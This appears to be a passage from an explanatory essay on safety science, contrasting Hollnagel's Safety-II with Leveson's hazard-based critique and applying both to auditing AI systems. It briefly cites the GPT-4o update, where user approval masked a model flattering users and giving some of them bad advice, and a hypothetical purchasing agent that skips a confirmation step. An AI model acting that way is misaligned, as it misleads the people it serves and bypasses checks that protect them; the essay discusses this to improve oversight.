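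### Should safety experts study success?

The psychologist Erik Hollnagel argues that organizations should study what goes right even if they have good records of what goes wrong. He and three colleagues make the case in *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (2013), a paper for EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic. If one event in 10,000 goes wrong, 9,999 go right, but most safety work focuses on the one failure. They call this approach Safety-I and their alternative Safety-II.

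Hollnagel and his colleagues believe that success and failure mostly have the same origins. People constantly adjust their work to conditions that no procedure anticipated. These adjustments are usually why things go well, but sometimes several of them combine to cause an accident. Investigators who don't know how the work is normally done may blame an accident on something that happens every day. They also point out that if safety means the absence of accidents, a perfectly safe organization has nothing to measure and can't show that its safety spending works. Hollnagel and his colleagues recommend observing everyday work while continuing to investigate accidents.

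Leveson (2020) argues in *Safety III* that Safety-I is a straw man, because engineers have long tried to prevent accidents before they happen. She calls Safety-II "a giant step backward." In a 2026 paper, she objects that "goes right" is too vague to guide anyone. For example, a chemical plant can meet its daily production target while releasing toxic chemicals. Leveson also warns that a run of successes makes people overconfident when the risk hasn't changed.

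Her alternative is to identify hazards, meaning conditions that can lead to a loss, and design the system to avoid them. For instance, hospitals can prevent staff from connecting a feeding tube to the wrong line by using feeding tube connectors that don't fit other lines.

The GPT-4o update resembled the chemical plant, because users' approval looked like success while the model gave some of them bad advice. This is a serious objection to relying on praise, but a weaker one to random audits, because reviewers can define a hazard first and then look for it in ordinary use, as Sharma and colleagues did. Leveson herself recommends monitoring everyday operations to check that the designers' assumptions still hold.

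Records of success can also help explain failures. Suppose an AI agent makes 10,000 purchases, 10 go wrong, and the agent skipped a confirmation step in 8 of those 10. Someone who studied only the failures would probably blame the skipped step. But if the agent also skipped it in 80 percent of the successful purchases, the failure rate is 0.1 percent with or without the step. If the agent skipped it in only 10 percent of the successful purchases, the failure rate is about 0.8 percent without the step and 0.02 percent with it, so the step is worth investigating.

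This comparison requires at least a few failures. If a hazard hasn't caused any yet, engineers have to work out how it could cause one, as Leveson recommends.
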